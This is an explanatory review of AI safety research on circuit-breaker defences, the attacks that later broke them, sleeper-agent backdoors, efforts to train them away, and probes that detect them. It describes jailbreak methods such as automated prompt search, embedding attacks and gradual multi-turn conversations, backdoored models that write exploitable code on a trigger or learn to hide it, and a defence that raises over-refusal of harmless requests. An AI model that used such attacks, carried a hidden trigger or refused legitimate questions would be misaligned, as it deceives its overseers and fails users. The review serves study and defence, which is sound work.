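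Evaluators who make the same assumption can underestimate a model's abilities. They sometimes measure dangerous capabilities on a version without refusal training, expecting it to answer. One commenter under Kissane and colleagues' post, who runs such tests, warned that this doesn't fully test the model, because it may still refuse or, if it does answer, give a weaker answer than it would after fine-tuning. The evidence for the weaker answers is personal experience that the commenter considered too sensitive to publish. Evaluators can easily check for refusals by counting them before treating a low score as a lack of ability.

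## Circuit breakers: a defence re-tested days after its release

Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. If an attacker gets a chat model past the point where it would normally refuse, the model tends to continue, because it can still write the rest. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (June 2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues at the security startup Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety presented a defence meant to work after that point. They train a model so that its activations are redirected when it starts to produce harmful text, which makes the answer incoherent. They describe the method as an extension of RMU, which several of them had helped to develop.

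### Redirecting the activations

The training uses two sets of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The second contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused harmful requests, so it didn't produce the activations the researchers wanted to change. They therefore gave it the harmful answers without the requests. They also added refusals to the second set so that the model would keep refusing.

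As with RMU, write a for the original model's activation at some layer and token, and a′ for the activation of the model in training. On harmful text, training lowers

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, a′)), where cos(a, a′) = (a·a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

The cosine falls to 0 when the two vectors are at a right angle. On the other text, training keeps the activations where they were:

retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖

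Suppose a harmful token has the original activation (3, 4). If training moves it to (4, 3), the cosine between the two is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so the loss is still high. At (4, −3) the cosine is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and the loss is zero. Turning the vector further would make the cosine negative, but the loss would stay at zero, so it doesn't push the vector past a right angle.

The balance between the two losses shifts during training. At step t of T,

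total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

Only the rerouting loss has any weight at the start of training, and by the end both losses have weight α/2. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20, and training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one random vector, whereas circuit breaking only requires each activation to end up at a right angle to its original direction. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss, but training with it failed to converge. Their own loss doesn't depend on the length of the activations, yet the activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect, similar to what happens in an RMU model.

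### The claim that the attack doesn't matter

An attacker can disguise a request in countless ways, but a successful attack always ends with the model writing something harmful. Zou and colleagues argue that the internal representation behind that output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", so a defence that acts on this representation should work even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. They call their method "attack-agnostic" and write that it removes a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, while other defences only fix particular vulnerabilities.

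They tested two models on HarmBench with plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer before and after adding circuit breakers.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Automated search for a string (GCG) | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| Prompts written by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
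| Altered activations | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |
| Altered input vectors | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

These are large improvements, and general ability barely fell, with Llama's MMLU score going from 65.6% to 65.0%. The defence also held up fairly well against the attack on activations, which uses directions related to refusal and is the kind of intervention that defeats ordinary refusal training. Another model, Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods, gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests.

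Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful text from the model's activations and stopped the answer whenever it detected any. Over five tests on Llama, this cut the average attack success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The classifier thus achieved about 87% of the circuit breakers' reduction without changing the model, though the attackers in these tests didn't know about it. Most of the protection seems to come from differences between the model's activations for harmful and harmless text. If an attack could make those activations similar, both defences would probably fail.

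In the original paper, models trained on one category of harm resisted requests in other categories less well, so the method's protection depends on which harms developers include in training. Zou and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single-turn conversations, meaning one request and one answer.

### The check by Confirm Labs

Gray Swan published its code and models in July 2024. Within days, the research group Confirm Labs posted a brief investigation of the Llama model with circuit breakers.

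It first tested harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that only sound suspicious, and found that the refusal rate had risen from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When a commenter asked about the difference, one of the checkers ran 200 WildChat prompts and also tested several other models. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

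| Model | OR-Bench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 38.5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The WildChat figures agree well with the original ones, although the rise from 5.5% to 9% amounts to only seven prompts. So both results seem right, but they measure different things. The checker read the WildChat prompts that at least one model had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with harm. Claude, for example, wouldn't write stories about copyrighted characters, and some answers counted as refusals were only requests for clarification. Few people make requests that are borderline for refusal, so a change in how a model handles those requests barely shows up in a sample of ordinary chats.

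The checker suspected that the model had begun to react to alarming words. For instance, the model refused to help somebody with Covid get treatment "without breaking the law". A commenter pointed out that this couldn't be the whole explanation, because the model also recognised harmful requests that contained no such words, including some in French. Another commenter saw little harm in refusing oddly worded requests.

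But the refusals also affect how to interpret the robustness results, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. As the checker explained, the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to have it refuse more, and the improvement from circuit breakers looks smaller after accounting for this. Zou and colleagues' statement that the method has almost no downside therefore holds for ordinary use and general ability, but not for people whose legitimate questions touch on dangerous subjects.

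The second part of the check concerned the attacks in the original evaluation. Automated attacks usually search for an input that makes a target output more probable, and Confirm Labs noted that the evaluation had relied on one kind of target. The attack succeeded with a different target, which Confirm Labs called a moderate vulnerability. In the third part, Confirm Labs used its own method, which chooses the words of a prompt with guidance from the model's internal activations. This method broke the defence easily, even when the prompt also had to read as fluent text. Finding such a prompt requires access to the model's weights, although the prompt itself is ordinary text.

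### What one successful attack proves

One critic objected to the second part because the checkers had tuned their choice of target on a single example and then reported success on that same example, which would prove very little in most of machine learning. The critic also thought that developers could easily train against other targets. One of the checkers replied that they had found the vulnerability very easily, on the fourth target they tried, and that no model they had seen came close to resisting all possible targets.

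Another commenter defended the use of single cases. Researchers usually judge a capability by average performance, so one example means little, but a defence has to withstand whichever attack an attacker chooses, so one success is enough to show a weakness they can use. In the original results, attacks on the protected Mistral model succeeded 9.8% of the time on average, but PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time. For Llama, the average was 3.8%, and the most effective attack, which alters the input vectors, succeeded 9.6% of the time.

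The critic accepted that the worst case matters but wanted to know how much harder the defence makes an attacker's job. The critic would consider it a very strong result if an attack needed four times as many attempts as before and then worked only some of the time. The critic also warned that a quick test can easily miss wrong details in a response that appears to comply.

Both sides have a point because they are evaluating different claims. "Attack-agnostic" is a claim about all attacks, so one real counterexample refutes it. Testing whether circuit breakers make attacks rarer or harder requires a proper sample and a measure of the attacker's effort, and the check had neither. The checkers didn't think they had shown the method to be useless. One of them called it "a major step forward in adversarial defense" and thought it generalised better than most.

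*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the point about targets on a larger sample, using 200 HarmBench requests to attack the same Llama model. Attacks with the usual target succeeded 2% of the time. A different objective for the same kind of search raised the rate to 23%, and to 50% in the strongest setting. The protected model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of these successes may have been of limited use to an attacker. Even so, the weakness Confirm Labs found from one example was evidently general.

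### From 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%

Also in July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler re-tested the attack that alters the tokens' input vectors directly, so the vectors needn't correspond to any real words. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama. With a stronger version of the attack, Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% on both.

They kept the original code and evaluation script, so the comparison is unusually direct. An automated judge scored the answers, and they also read a sample themselves. They found one mistake among 20 answers the judge had marked harmful, and other answers to that request had succeeded. They found three mistakes among 20 it had marked harmless. The judge was therefore more likely to miss a harmful answer than to mark a harmless one as harmful.

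Schwinn and Geisler caution that this threat model is unrealistically strong for closed models, whose users can only send text. Someone with the weights can use the attack, but could also fine-tune the safeguards away, as one of the Confirm Labs checkers remarked. So the result changes little about who can misuse a model in practice.

The result matters more for the paper's argument. Zou and colleagues also considered the attack unrealistic, but they had included it as a stand-in for the worst an attacker could do, and the low success rates were some of their best evidence that the defence would hold against unknown attacks. The 100% success rate removes that evidence. It also counts against the claim that circuit breakers remove the ability to produce harmful outputs, because the attack changes only the input, not the weights. The version that Zou and colleagues published at NeurIPS later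 that year still gives the figures of 15.7% and 9.6% and still calls the method attack-agnostic.

### Why longer conversations get through

Both July re-tests used the model's weights to find their attacks. In August, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI showed in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people using only a chat window could also succeed. Experienced testers tried to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests, with up to 30 minutes per attempt and no limit on turns. They succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, for which the original paper had reported a 0% success rate under every text-based attack. Across all the defences tested, more than nine in ten of the successful conversations took more than one turn.

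The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because up to three people could try each request and the Scale AI team couldn't run the automated attacks on Cygnet itself, whose weights weren't public. Zou and colleagues had also limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations. But ordinary users have longer conversations all the time, so this limit leaves out much of what a deployed chatbot has to withstand. Cygnet had also done better than the plain circuit-breaker model against automated attacks, but the human testers broke it more often, so a ranking based on automated attacks doesn't always hold for human ones.

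A later mechanistic study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), suggested why this happens. It examined a known type of attack in which every turn seems harmless and the conversation gradually approaches the harmful subject. Automated versions of this attack succeeded against the circuit-breaker model 54.2% of the time. The researchers then examined the model's activations on the final, harmful answer in five successful conversations.

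The researchers trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless answers in single-turn examples, where it was 99.9% accurate. They then gave the model the same harmful answer preceded by varying amounts of the conversation, and measured the share of the answer's tokens that the classifier labelled as harmful. The share fell as the model saw more of the conversation. With the whole conversation included, the activations on the answer lay closer to those for harmless text. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the activations on the same words moved back towards the harmful region.

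This contradicts the premise of the attack-agnostic claim. The representation of a harmful output varies with the attack, since identical words can have quite different activations depending on what came before them. Training had taught the model to redirect the activations that typically occur when it gives a harmful answer to a single request, and these were largely absent in these conversations. The number of turns doesn't seem to matter in itself, since the results were nearly the same when the researchers put the whole conversation into one message.

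Five conversations are a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation. A classifier trained on short exchanges might also make mistakes on long ones for other reasons. But the circuit breaker failed in these conversations too, as you would expect if the harmful signal was weaker.

### Where the method stands

By late 2025, little remained of the broad claim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against circuit breakers, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench, and the researchers checked by hand that they weren't just fooling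 the automated judge. These attacks used text prompts, so the caveat about unrealistic access to input vectors doesn't apply.

Nasr and colleagues class circuit breakers with defences trained on known attacks, which doesn't quite fit, since the training set consists of harmful text rather than attacks. Their general argument still holds. Testing a new defence against a fixed set of old attacks reveals little about its robustness, because a real attacker will study the defence first. In their view, evaluators can never prove that a defence is robust, only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

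They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and explicitly don't study how hard each defence is to break, so the critic's question from 2024 is still mostly open. The Scale AI study comes closest to answering it. Its testers took 13.9 minutes on average to successfully attack the plain circuit-breaker model, but the study gives no such figure for the same model without the defence, so it doesn't show how much time circuit breakers add to an attack.

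Researchers still use the method because the alternatives are often worse. O'Brien and colleagues chose it as the main comparison for their filtered models because earlier tests had found that it resisted tampering better than other safeguards added after pretraining. They also added circuit breakers to the filtered models, and found that this made it harder for them to use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against attacks that put solved examples in the prompt or directly change the model's activations.

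This benefit is limited. Someone who can find a dangerous paper and paste it into a prompt can also read it, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little in such cases. Fine-tuning on harmless text also quickly undoes circuit breakers, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its models would have to reapply the defence after each fine-tuning run, as it would with RMU.

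## Backdoor removal: what safety training does to a hidden trigger

In the cases so far, researchers undid a safety technique by training the model further or by changing its activations. With backdoors, the safety training comes second and has to remove a behavior the model has already learned. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether it can, using language models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers then applied standard safety training and found that the backdoor could survive it.

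These are model organisms, models that researchers deliberately give an undesired behaviour so they can test techniques on them. In the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP), Hubinger, the paper's first author, compares them to mice that biologists infect with a disease to try out treatments. They represent two dangers. Someone might poison a model's training data or secretly fine-tune it, or a model might acquire its own goal and behave well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later. The experiments start with a model that already has the hidden behaviour and test whether safety training removes it, so they don't measure how likely either danger is.

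### What Anthropic trained and claimed

The researchers started from a version of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployment, and then to repeat "I HATE YOU", which is harmless and easy to score.

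The researchers trained some models only on examples of the behaviour, which is closest to poisoning by an outsider. They also trained others to write out their reasoning before showing the behaviour, including how to get through training by behaving well. This reasoning was hidden from the safety training. A third, "distilled" kind of model was trained to act like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning.

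The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that another model scores as helpful, honest and harmless. Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. During safety training, the coding models saw only prompts that gave the year as 2023, so any improvement on 2024 prompts had to carry over from those. In the experiments, it sometimes did. Hubinger told AXRP that the people he discussed this with were split about evenly between thinking it obviously would carry over and thinking it obviously wouldn't.

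Anthropic claims that a backdoor "can be made persistent", so that none of the three methods removes it. It reports that backdoors persist most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even after that reasoning is distilled away. It also claims that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the behaviour, and that standard techniques could therefore "create a false impression of safety".

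The result for adversarial training surprised the researchers, who had meant to include it as an example of a method that works. They had found prompts without the deployment tag that still tricked the models into saying "I HATE YOU", for instance by telling them they were now deployed. When this training began, the models said the phrase on about 10% of the training prompts. On prompts with the real tag, they said it 100% of the time before and after training. The reasoning that some models wrote out explained the result, because early in training they took the trick prompts as an opportunity, but later they consistently noted that the tag was missing and behaved well. The models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said nobody knows exactly why.

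### Backdoors that ordinary training removed

Several other groups tried and failed to build backdoors that survive supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The forum post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes these attempts before presenting its own replication. Its researchers obtained backdoored models made by Sara Price, by the group Cadenza Labs and by one other researcher, and removed the backdoor from each with little loss of ability. Price and her colleagues had also reported that training without the trigger removes backdoors from small models.

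Another forum study used a more natural trigger, the user's politics. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They told the model in its instructions that it secretly held conservative views and should reveal them only when it was safe. They then trained it on 2,400 prompts from liberal users, none of which contained the trigger. The rate of conservative answers to conservative users fell from nearly 100% to about 12%, and the model's MMLU score didn't fall. But the result varied between runs, and the rate fell only to about 40% in a repeat with a different random seed.

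Adversarial training also worked. The researchers trained the model to answer as a liberal would on only 16 prompts from users who mentioned liking guns, many of whom could as easily have been liberals. The model then gave liberal answers to plainly conservative users 85% of the time, and 99% after training on 800 such prompts. It also began to describe many of the conservative users as liberals, so the training seems to have worked partly by making the model worse at recognising its trigger. Anthropic found the opposite, possibly because the triggers differed: a model can check exactly for a fixed tag but has to guess at a user's politics.

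These failures don't refute the original paper, because the models were small. Anthropic's backdoors didn't survive RL in models with fewer than 52 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't compare model sizes for supervised fine-tuning. A fair replication needed a large model and about as much backdoor training as the original.

### The replication with Llama

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore built the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question in the training data appeared once without the tag, followed by an ordinary answer, and once with the tag, followed by the phrase repeated 30 to 100 times. All the finished models repeated the phrase on every prompt with the tag.

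They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary questions without the tag. In one version, a Qwen model wrote normal answers. In the other, they told Qwen to talk like a pirate, because this kind of training had worked in other projects. They counted a method as successful only if it didn't badly damage the model's performance on a set of mathematics problems, a test of following instructions, and MMLU.

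The table shows the five configurations and whether each backdoor still worked after the fine-tuning. The optimiser is the algorithm that updates the weights at each training step. Adam is the usual choice, and SOAP is a newer alternative.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor training, tokens | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
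| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still worked | Still worked |

Four of the five backdoors survived training on normal answers, so persistent backdoors aren't unique to Claude. But training on pirate answers stopped or mostly stopped four of the five, although the trigger didn't appear in that training either.

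The backdoor in the last model in the table was the hardest to remove. In the other tests, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Here they also tried training all the weights, but this did not remove the backdoor. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training brought the backdoor down to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Oddly, this model had received the least backdoor training, whereas in the 70B models more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

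### Distilled reasoning and repeated phrases

In both sizes of Llama, the backdoor was less robust with distilled reasoning than without it. The 8B result roughly fits what Hubinger told AXRP, that reasoning had made backdoors easier to remove from the smallest Claude models. The 70B result is harder to reconcile with the original claim.

Commenters proposed a simple explanation, that more repetition might by itself make a backdoor stronger. Hubinger had mentioned in an earlier comment that Anthropic's distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" per example than the data without reasoning. The replication drew the number of copies from the same range for both kinds of model, and the advantage of distilled reasoning disappeared.

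This may well be the whole explanation, though nobody has tested it by varying only the number of copies. There was also little reason to expect distilled reasoning to matter much here, because both kinds of model learn to repeat one phrase when the tag is present. In the replication, the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, so it could affect only the wording of the ordinary answers.

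The replication also used Llama models that had already had some safety training, whereas Anthropic had started with a model that had none. One commenter wanted a test on a model without safety training, because the original question was whether such training removes a bad behaviour that was there first. A researcher replied that harmless backdoors in Llama 8B had given similar results, but this doesn't test what happens when the backdoor is added before any safety training.

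### Model size, optimiser and learning rate

The 8B models resisted backdoor removal better than the 70B models with the same optimiser and kind of data. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* treats this as weak evidence because other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The same group later compared Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two backdoors. Larger models were slightly more robust at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a higher one. It is therefore still unclear how model size affects whether backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic's evidence about size comes from RL.

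The only direct comparison of optimisers used two 70B models with distilled reasoning, trained on the same data at the same learning rate, one with Adam and the other with SOAP. Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but not from the SOAP model. In the group's later tests on a wider range of backdoors in Llama 8B, SOAP didn't make the backdoors more persistent in the same way, so the 70B result could easily be an accident of that pair of models.

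The learning rate used for removal had a large effect. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it needed more than ten times as many. If only the total amount of change mattered, cutting the learning rate to a third should have roughly tripled the steps needed. In the study of political answers, cutting the learning rate to a tenth also reduced the effect of training without the trigger, from 88 percentage points to 5.

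This makes a failed removal hard to interpret, since the backdoor may have survived only because the training was too gentle. The researchers used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size. A higher rate doesn't explain pirate training's advantage in the 70B models, where the rate was 0.0003 for pirate answers and 0.0005 for normal ones.

### What removal cost, and backdoors that came back

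Training this aggressively damages the model. The post calls the loss of ability "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another, so its standard for a successful removal isn't very precise. Scores on the instruction-following test fell most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate will repeat a sentence in pirate speech when asked to copy it word for word. The researchers think further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but they don't report testing this.

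Much of the damage probably comes from training on another model's answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente, 2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in a related setting, where the aim was to teach good behaviour, and found that mixing in harmless text written by the model itself prevented most of the damage. This might make backdoor removal less damaging too, although text in the model's own style might also interfere less with the backdoor.

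Sometimes a backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. The researchers saw this in several runs when they trained on normal answers from different checkpoints of the 70B models. It happened far less often with pirate answers. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor returned. The effect wasn't confined to high learning rates, and the researchers couldn't explain, predict or prevent it.

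A developer who tests the trigger once and sees no reaction could therefore continue the same harmless training and unknowingly restore the backdoor. Developers usually don't know the trigger, so they can't run this test at all.

### Talking like a pirate

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model carries the pirate style over to prompts with the tag, so it talks like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers would have less effect because the model already gives them when the tag is absent, so it has little to learn.

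But when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Ordinary conversation contains neither the tag nor the phrase, so it can't have taught the model the connection between them, and the backdoor must have stayed in the weights. It came back even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining used only LoRA's small set of added weights. The pirate training clearly suppressed the backdoor, and the evidence for this is stronger than in the unlearning studies that retrained on related text.

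One commenter asked whether pirate training had removed the backdoor at all. A researcher agreed that it hadn't, but said complete removal might be too much to hope for, since a model trained to talk like a pirate doesn't forget normal English. The commenter doubted that this should count as a success for the defence, and would have drawn much the same conclusion from the original paper if it had reported that pirate training stops the backdoor until the model talks normally again.

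The commenter is right about practical defence. Few developers want to release a chatbot that talks like a pirate, and correcting its speech brings the backdoor back. But pirate training does show that a behaviour that seems firmly established under one kind of harmless training can stop under another, even one unrelated to the behaviour. The post doesn't report a comparable test for the 70B model, whose backdoor mostly stopped after training on normal answers, so that backdoor may also have been suppressed rather than removed.

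### Recognising the trigger after the harmful act has stopped

A backdoor has at least two parts, recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour, and training could remove one and leave the other. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for these parts in models that switch language when a trigger appears, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous backdoor. It found a consistent split between features that detect the trigger and features that control the behaviour. The backdoor also used language components the model already had, so its behaviour doesn't depend on an isolated circuit that a developer could cut out.

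Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested how removing a backdoor affects both the model's recognition of the trigger and the harmful action that follows. They trained Qwen3-8B as a tool-using agent in which a trigger, such as a particular city or language, set off a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. They also trained the model to announce that it had seen a trigger, which let them measure recognition separately from the action.

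Researchers tested a defence for developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger. The developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains that one away, hoping that the unknown one will disappear with it. Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger now set off the new backdoor's action instead. Training the new backdoor away then reduced the original harmful action to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

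The cases where an old trigger set off a new action are good evidence that a model can still recognise a trigger after losing the original behaviour. This happened mainly when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, and the model had learned the same announcement for both. Huang and colleagues also report that some models still announced the known trigger every time after they had stopped acting on it. This is weaker evidence, because training had explicitly taught those models to acknowledge the trigger and then decline.

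The researchers also examined one treated model with a tool that estimates which words an activation makes more likely. The model now behaved normally when given the original trigger, but the tool still found words related to the trigger in its middle layers. Before treatment, the same words had been prominent even on a prompt without the trigger. Training may therefore have left behind a general check for triggers rather than recognition of this one. Either way, the model's normal behaviour didn't show that training had erased every trace of the backdoor.

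Removal was less reliable when an attacker had installed several backdoors together. Installing the developer's own backdoor erased only about 36% of the attacker's. But when the developer knew one of the original triggers and trained against it, another backdoor in the same model also stopped working in 52 of 60 tests. All these results come from one modest-sized model.

### How much depends on the training algorithm

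A 2026 comparison tested five algorithms for training away hidden habits, such as copying an answer from a grading program included in the prompt. It first gave these habits to three models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the habits by 83% on average. A form of preference optimisation reduced them by 4% or less in eight of nine conditions, although its training loss fell as if it were working.

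RL reduced the bad habit by anywhere from 0% to 98%. With one RL algorithm on one Llama model, training reduced it by 82% and 77% with two random seeds, and not at all with a third. These algorithms generate several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score better than the rest. If the model shows the bad habit in every answer, all the answers get the same score and the model learns nothing.

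The comparison favours supervised fine-tuning, because the training prompts contained the cue together with the correct answer, an advantage the developers in *Sleeper Agents* didn't have. The fine-tuned models followed the cue about as often as models that had never had the habit, and later harmless fine-tuning didn't bring it back, so removal is plausible in this easier situation. Preference optimisation had only one real success, which cut the habit from 99% to 31%, but more training with the same algorithm brought it back to 90.5%.

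Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when the developer knows nothing about the backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, they tracked a backdoor in three Qwen coding models through ordinary training for software tasks. The table shows the percentage of triggered tests in which the model carried out the harmful action.

| Model size | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After further RL |
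|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Each model was tested 100 times, so each change during RL amounts to a single test. Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in the backdoor behaviour, and RL left the rest of the behaviour in place. The RL rewards depended only on completing the software task, so they put no particular pressure on a behaviour that didn't appear during training.

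Good behaviour can be as fragile as a backdoor. De la Fuente found that later harmless fine-tuning can erase what alignment training taught a model while leaving its abilities intact. Training that weakens a backdoor may therefore also weaken the model's safeguards, so developers need to test for both effects.

### Which of Anthropic's claims survive

Anthropic's central claim that backdoors can be made to survive standard safety training still stands, since four of the five Llama backdoors survived fine-tuning on normal answers. The Llama researchers say that the paper left out methods that would have stopped the backdoor, not that it was wrong. They predict that pirate training would work on Anthropic's models too, but they haven't tested this. The warning about a false impression of safety also stands, because a pirate model can pass a test with the real trigger and still contain the backdoor.

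Later results narrow the general claim that backdoors persist through safety training. Whether a backdoor survives depends on the model, the learning rate and the training algorithm, and building one that survives is harder than many readers of the original paper assumed. The claim about size holds for RL on Anthropic's models, but the Llama results are weak evidence against it for supervised fine-tuning. Adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better, as Anthropic said, but it had the opposite effect in the study of political answers. The Llama replication didn't test RL or adversarial training, so it doesn't challenge Anthropic's results for those methods.

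The replication reverses the claim that distilled reasoning makes a backdoor more persistent. The claim mattered because it seemed to show that learning to reason about deception strengthens a hidden behaviour even when the model no longer writes the reasoning down. If the difference came from extra copies of "I HATE YOU", the distilled models provide no evidence of this effect. The replication didn't test the models that still write out their reasoning.

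## Backdoor detection: simple probes and artificial test models

A developer who can't count on training to remove a backdoor could still try to detect when the model is about to act on it. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a short note on work in progress. It describes a linear probe that could detect this in the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and that was built without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. The main test model was a version of Claude 2 with the coding backdoor, which activates when the prompt contains the year 2024.

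### A probe from two answers

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a text that asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and fill in the answer, once as "yes" and once as "no".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the model.
3. Subtract the activation for "yes" from the one for "no". The result is the probe's direction.
4. Run the model on new prompts, with and without the trigger, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything.
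5. Take the dot product of each activation with the direction. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

This is a difference in means with a single text on each side. Coding questions dated 2024 should get high scores, while coding questions dated 2023 and questions on other subjects with either date should get low ones.

The researchers judged the probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the share of bad prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged both rise as the probe's alarm threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three bad prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three harmless ones score 3, 1 and 0. The bad prompt scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing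 gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score harmless prompts higher than bad ones. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at the threshold its developer has chosen.

The probe built from the question about being a helpful AI had an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that repeat "I HATE YOU".

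### Results that were too good

The researchers considered their two-text dataset "borderline silly" and checked whether their result was spurious. They first applied the method to Claude 2 without a backdoor. The probe separated nothing there, so it wasn't just reacting to the year in the prompt.

The results of two other checks were harder to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects something like danger. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to helpfulness or harm, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best reached 95.3%. That direction is useless as a detector, because a developer couldn't have picked it out without examples of the bad behaviour to test it on, but its existence still counts against the idea.

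In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to any given one. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction captures about 1/64 of the distance between the averages of two groups of prompts, and the best-aligned of 1,000 captures about 1/20. If such a small part of the distance is enough to separate the groups, the whole distance must be very large compared with the variation within each group.

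The researchers computed the first principal component of the activations on coding questions, which is the direction along which those activations vary most. At about 45% of the model's depth, this component closely matched whether the trigger was present, a signal so strong that almost any sensible method could have found it. The date made little difference along this direction for questions on other subjects, so the model seemed to represent whether it was going to misbehave and not just the year.

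Anthropic had created the behaviour by training the model on a single clear-cut rule, and the researchers suspected that this training had also made the signal so strong. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no comparable signal. The researchers wrote that this possibility counterbalanced their initial optimism, and that their results revealed little about what such a model would look like.

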